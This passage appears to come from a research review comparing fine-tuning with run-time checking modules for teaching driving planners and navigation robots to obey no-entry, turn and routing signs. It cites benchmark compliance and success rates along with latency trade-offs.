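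In the group of scenarios that includes no-entry signs, banned turns and one-way streets, the planner PlanT-2 obeyed the sign and reached its destination in 1.1% of episodes before fine-tuning and 58.4% afterwards. The fine-tuned planner relied on information about the sign, as it did across the whole benchmark. In a smaller paired test of this group, removing that information reduced its success from 65.6% to 23.4% and its compliance from 98.2% to 50.9%.

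For one of the routing signs, the planner complied in every episode but succeeded in only 36.0% of them, with many collisions and departures from the road. Training on legal routes can therefore teach an agent to avoid a shortcut before it can drive the detour reliably. The planner receives each sign's identity from the simulator, so these results show that training can fix failures to act on a sign, but not that the planner could find a small sign in an image.

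Two walking agents learn from a penalty to give up shorter routes. *ABot-N0* (2026) argues that an agent that only copies demonstrations may learn to stay on the pavement without learning that flowerbeds and traffic lanes are off limits. Its training therefore follows imitation with reinforcement learning, which heavily penalizes paths that cross lawns, restricted lanes or people. This stage changes only the part of the model that produces movements, so the rest should keep what it has learned about the scene.

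*SocialNav* (2025) uses the same kind of reinforcement learning and tests the agent in environments it has not seen. The agent keeps to walkways where a baseline often takes shorter routes through restricted areas, and the paper reports no loss of navigation performance. This is direct evidence that training can make an agent reject an open path because it is restricted. But the cue here is the type of ground, which fills much of the image, whereas a "No Entry" sign may cover only a few pixels and the road beyond it may look normal.

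Training a model to answer questions about rules is less direct. *VbotNav-0* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer about a crosswalk mentions only yielding to pedestrians. After training on questions and answers, its answer also mentions stopping. Better answers could help with "did not understand it" failures, but they don't show that the robot would stop.

### Retraining compared with run-time checks

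Wen and colleagues prefer a run-time module partly because they argue that retraining is expensive and lowers overall navigation performance. The study they cite for this compares ways of training foundation models on a card game and a street-navigation task, neither of which involves obeying prohibiting signs. Hoftijzer's agent did score six points lower in familiar houses after retraining, but GuidedNav improved, and SocialNav reports no loss. None of these agents learned to obey signs, so the effect of teaching FLAME to do so on its overall navigation performance is unknown.

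Retraining takes more work before the agent is used, but the agent then runs faster because it needs no extra model to check its moves. *TrafficSignBench* ran eight rule-following planners on 23,200 training scenarios to collect demonstrations. GuidedNav takes 81 milliseconds per move on one graphics card, while the larger version of SNRM added about a second to FLAME's average step.

Run-time checks should adapt more easily to new rules. SNRM looks up signs in a list of 177 rule names, so an engineer can add a name without retraining the agent, and the VLM may already be able to interpret the sign. *TrafficSignBench* tests the fine-tuned planner on new roads but with the same 34 signs it trained on, so the results don't show whether the planner would follow an unfamiliar sign.

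In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a driving model fine-tuned on demonstrations followed a safe-speed rule in 100% of cases on wet roads but only 43.6% on icy ones. Reinforcement learning with the rule in the reward raised compliance on icy roads to 100%. The model had to slow down rather than take a detour, but the result shows that copying examples of a rule may not teach an agent every situation where the rule applies.

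The road-works test by Miki and colleagues shows the advantage of a general model that reads signs during the trip. Their robot obeyed the signs, but a version guided only by geometry walked into the construction site. ViNT, which followed stored images of the route, also ignored the signs. ViNT could follow arrows after it was retrained for SignNav, but the retraining added new inputs and used many examples made for that purpose.

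A run-time check also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, apart from any delay, on streets where the check detects no sign, whereas retraining can alter every decision, including those unrelated to signs. But a check can only stop or redirect the agent, which may then be on a detour it never learned to follow. Training on such detours could improve the agent's ability both to obey the sign and to find the way back.

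*TrafficSignBench* allows a comparison between adding explicit rules at run time and fine-tuning the same planner, PlanT-2. The planner obeyed the sign and reached its destination in 67.3% of cases with the rules and 72.3% after fine-tuning, averaged over scenario types. For routing signs, the figures were 38.8% with the rules and 58.4% after fine-tuning. The comparison is limited because the fine-tuned version had the advantage of learning from the best routes of eight planners, some of which handled detours better than PlanT-2.

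The demonstrations came from planners with run-time rules, so the two approaches can work together. Engineers could run FLAME with SNRM on Touchdown's training streets, keep the trips that obeyed every sign and reached the goal, and train FLAME on them. They would also need trips past harmless signs and trips through the same junctions with no sign, or FLAME might learn to avoid any red board. Testing the retrained FLAME on different streets with SNRM switched off would show whether it had learned to use the signs itself.
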